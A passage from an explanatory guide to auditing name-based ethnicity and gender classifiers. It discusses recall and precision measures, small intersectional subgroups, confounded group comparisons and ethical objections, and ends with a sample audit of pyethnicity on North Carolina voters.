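| Contact list | 28% | 0.90 | 65% | 0.98 |

Precision gain is the same in both rows because it equals 1 − (false-label rate ÷ recall), which doesn't depend on the base rate. That makes it a fair way to compare how well a tool separates groups of different sizes. But it doesn't help someone about to use the contact list, who needs to know that 72% of the people labelled Black are not Black.

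Recall gain misleads in the opposite way. The tool misses 35 of every 100 Black people in both populations, yet its recall gain rises from 0.81 to 0.98 because Black people are rarer on the contact list. An auditor should therefore publish plain recall and put recall gain next to it.

### Groups inside groups

A good score for a broad group can hide a bad one for some of its members. Partnership on AI's *Risks to Communities* gives the example of Hmong communities in the United States. Many are severely disadvantaged, but statistics for Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders as a whole make them look better off.

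The split of errors between men and women also varies by ethnic group. In the survey by Lockhart and colleagues, women made up 88% of the Vietnamese scholars whom Genderize.io misgendered but only 46% of the Japanese ones. A single correction for "Asian women" would therefore be wrong for both groups.

An auditor can't infer how well a tool will classify a group from the group's size. *Equal accuracy for Andrew and Abubakar* tested EthnicityEstimator, a British tool built on census data, and found a recall of 68% for British people, 80% for Pakistanis and 95% for Chinese people. The paper measures inequality as the average deviation between groups' recalls, which was 23% for this tool and 16% for NamePrism. This measure is useful for comparing tools, but a tool that found only 40% of every group would have a deviation of zero. Even when recall is equal, the tool's count of people in each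 group can be wrong.

Dividing people further creates many small subgroups. Four ethnic groups, two sexes and four age bands make 32. If an auditor tests each one at the usual 5% level and the tests are independent, there is an 81% chance of at least one false alarm. Sutariya and Petersen advise against picking subgroups to test after seeing the results. They compare each subgroup with the people who differ from it on every attribute, for example young women with older men. This takes 32 tests instead of the 496 needed to compare every pair. They then apply a standard correction for multiple tests.

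Evaluators often drop a group that is too small or merge it into "other", as *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) observes. Both choices hide the people most likely to have a problem. It's better to publish the group's size and an interval, even a wide one. Lockhart and colleagues withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people because such figures are unreliable and might let readers identify someone. An auditor who withholds a result can still list the group and mark it as too small to report.

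Statistical models can also borrow information from related groups. The structured regression paper reports reliable estimates for groups of fewer than 25, and *Model-based metrics* (2021) found much narrower intervals for small groups and often more accurate estimates. With names, though, borrowing can hide real differences between groups. Suppose a tool recognises 5 of 12 Hmong people as Asian (42%) and 75% of Asian people overall. A model that gives the wider category the weight of 24 people would estimate the Hmong recall at (5 + 18) ÷ 36, or 64%. If Hmong names really are harder for the tool, that estimate hides most of the problem, so the auditor should also publish the raw 5 out of 12.

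*KAISEN* (2026), a study of audits in medicine, points out that an audit may find no disparity because there is none, because the auditor tested the wrong features, or because the group was too small, and that the printed result looks the same in each case. Readers can judge the last explanation if the auditor reports the smallest difference the test could have detected. With 30 people in each of two groups and recalls near 65%, a difference would have to be at least about 24 points to be statistically significant. With 350 in each, 7 points would be enough.

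### Comparing groups that differ in other ways

Reporting results by group became common after 2019, when Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards. These are short documents that developers publish with a model to describe its intended uses and its performance for different groups. Later research has mostly been about how readers misinterpret tables of results by group.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will usually perform differently for two groups if the groups differ in other respects. Checking whether scores are equal across groups is therefore not enough to tell whether a model is fair.

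BIFSG gives an example. Noah Dasanaike's study of married surnames found that it recognised 90.6% of White women and 55.2% of Asian women, against 91.9% of White men and 64.8% of Asian men. Take a company whose female staff are 80% White and 20% Asian, while its male staff are 40% White and 60% Asian:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Women | 83.5% |
| Men | 75.6% |
| Men, reweighted to the women's ethnic mix | 86.5% |

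The raw figures make the tool look about 8 points better for women, though it is worse for women in both ethnic groups. After reweighting, it is 3 points worse for women. Pfohl and colleagues recommend this kind of controlled comparison alongside the ordinary table. They reweight the whole population to match each subgroup on a chosen variable, then compare the subgroup's score with the reweighted population's score. A remaining difference means the chosen variable doesn't explain the gap.

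Tests of the method used simulated data and census survey records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. Differences in people's characteristics explained the gaps between ethnic groups better for income than for insurance.

Pfohl and colleagues warn that a model that fits the data badly can pass a controlled comparison, because the method can't distinguish poor fit from a real difference between populations. Their results also assume that the test data represent the target population. If Black people with distinctive names were more likely than other Black people to answer an auditor's survey, recall would look too high, and reweighting the answers by ethnicity wouldn't reveal the error.

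A gap may also come from the threshold rather than the tool's ability to separate people. In a test on chest X-rays, Sutariya and Petersen found that a model's rate of correctly ruling out a healthy result differed between racial groups, but its ability to rank patients didn't differ significantly. The same threshold fell at a different point for each group. An auditor who finds this pattern in a name classifier should look at the labelling rule before collecting more names.

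*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* uses a census comparison to show that changing the population weights changes the reported disparity, even when the records and predictions stay the same. The paper also cites Simson and colleagues, who found that merging groups or excluding people can produce different fairness scores from the same predictions. An auditor who makes any of these choices should also publish the results under the alternatives.

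### When not to classify

Some researchers think that many uses should never get as far as an audit. Lockhart and colleagues propose five principles:

1. Refuse when inference isn't justified, in theory or ethically.
2. Use names to study how others see people, not how people see themselves.
3. Build the tool for a specific population, with knowledge of its naming customs.
4. Classify only the groups that the tool recognises accurately.
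5. Use the results only in aggregate, and check them on the target population.

On the first principle, they observe that scholars rarely try to infer sexuality, disability or class from names, although that information would also be useful. They think race and gender are treated differently because many people wrongly believe that inferring them works well and harms nobody. On the third, they cite a model of religiosity that would be useless almost anywhere outside Indramayu, in Indonesia, where parents' choice between Javanese, Indonesian and Arabic names is a strong sign of how religious they are.

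In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can measure a tool's error without asking people who they are, and that an error rate from one population doesn't carry over to another. By that argument, readers should not take seriously any name-based result that lacks self-reported data from the same setting. The paper also objects both to giving an uninformative name the majority group's label and to leaving it out.

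Their ethical case is that errors do real harm and fall unequally. Gender tools misgender trans people and erase non-binary people, and governments can use inferred ethnicity or religion to target persecuted groups. Accuracy would make that last use worse, so no audit score could justify it. (They overstate one figure, giving overall error rates of up to 86%. In the survey they cite, 86% is the accuracy of the best race tool, not an error rate.)

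People who measure disparities reply that asking people to identify themselves is often impossible. Santamaría and Mihaljević (2018), in *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services*, agree that self-identification is more accurate and more ethical, but call automated inference "unavoidable" in large studies of historical publications. A year later, the same two researchers and two coauthors concluded that studies of publications can be gender-inclusive only if they don't use names or photographs as proxies for gender. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* also defends inference for aggregate figures, because surveys can't reach everyone in such a large dataset and employers' records are neither open nor linked to publications.

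*Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024) builds on BISG to measure bias in algorithms while protecting people's data. A report by the Center for Democracy and Technology (2024) covers ways to measure fairness by asking about, observing or inferring people's demographic traits, and argues that careful handling of the data matters as much as the method.

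Critics and defenders disagree less about totals than about individuals. The critics' fifth principle allows checked aggregates, which are mostly what the defenders want. For labels attached to individuals, such as one that decides which advertisement a person sees, the critics have the better argument, because those are the labels that are most often wrong for small groups.

Auditors have the strongest reason to infer ethnicity from names when they can't ask the people concerned, but then they also can't check the classifier's errors. When they can ask, a survey may make the classifier unnecessary. If a list is 3% Black, a random sample of 1,000 answers would put the Black share at 3%, give or take 1 point, without using names. A classifier is worth using despite its errors mainly when someone needs finer detail than a survey can give, such as the trend in each of 50 counties, and has a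 survey good enough to check the classifier.

### A sample report

The report below covers the use of pyethnicity, the most accurate single tool in Pipal and colleagues' comparison, to label North Carolina voters by ethnicity. The target population is the 1.85 million voters in Xin and colleagues' study, who come from 100 of the state's ZIP codes. The test sample is the 19,998 voters whom Pipal and colleagues drew by self-reported group. The counts here may be off by up to three people because Pipal and colleagues publish each row of the confusion matrix as shares.

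| Stated group | Labelled White | Labelled Black | Labelled Hispanic | Labelled Asian | No label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4,385 | 465 | 110 | 40 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Black | 1,700 | 3,205 | 60 | 35 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Hispanic | 535 | 175 | 4,240 | 45 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Asian | 402 | 108 | 195 | 2,293 | 0 | 2,998 |
| Other | 910 | 484 | 248 | 358 | 0 | 2,000 |

The next table reweights these results to the target population. The precision intervals treat its make-up as known.

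| Group | Coverage | Recall (95% interval) | Precision in the target population | Share of target voters | Share who would get the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 100% | 87.7% (86.7–88.6) | 85% (±1) | 66.9% | 68.7% |
| Black | 100% | 64.1% (62.7–65.5) | 68% (±2) | 23.4% | 22.2% |
| Hispanic | 100% | 84.8% (83.8–85.8) | 66% (±3) | 5.1% | 6.5% |
| Asian | 100% | 76.5% (75.0–78.0) | 51% (±4) | 1.7% | 2.6% |
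| Other | 100% | 0% | No such label | 3.0% | 0% |
| Accuracy, pyethnicity | | | 79.2% | | |
| Accuracy, labelling everyone White | | | 66.9% | | |

For calibration, the tool's probabilities implied that 24.7% of the test sample was Black, and the true share was 25.0%. A full report would give the same comparison for the other groups and for each probability band.

Someone could use these labels to estimate the share of voters who are Black, and the result would be about one percentage point too low. The estimate is close because the errors almost cancel. The tool misses 36% of Black voters, and 32% of the people it labels Black are not Black. If someone used the labels to write to Asian voters, about half of the letters would go to people who aren't Asian, and a fifth of all the letters would go to the 3% of voters who chose a category that the tool doesn't have.
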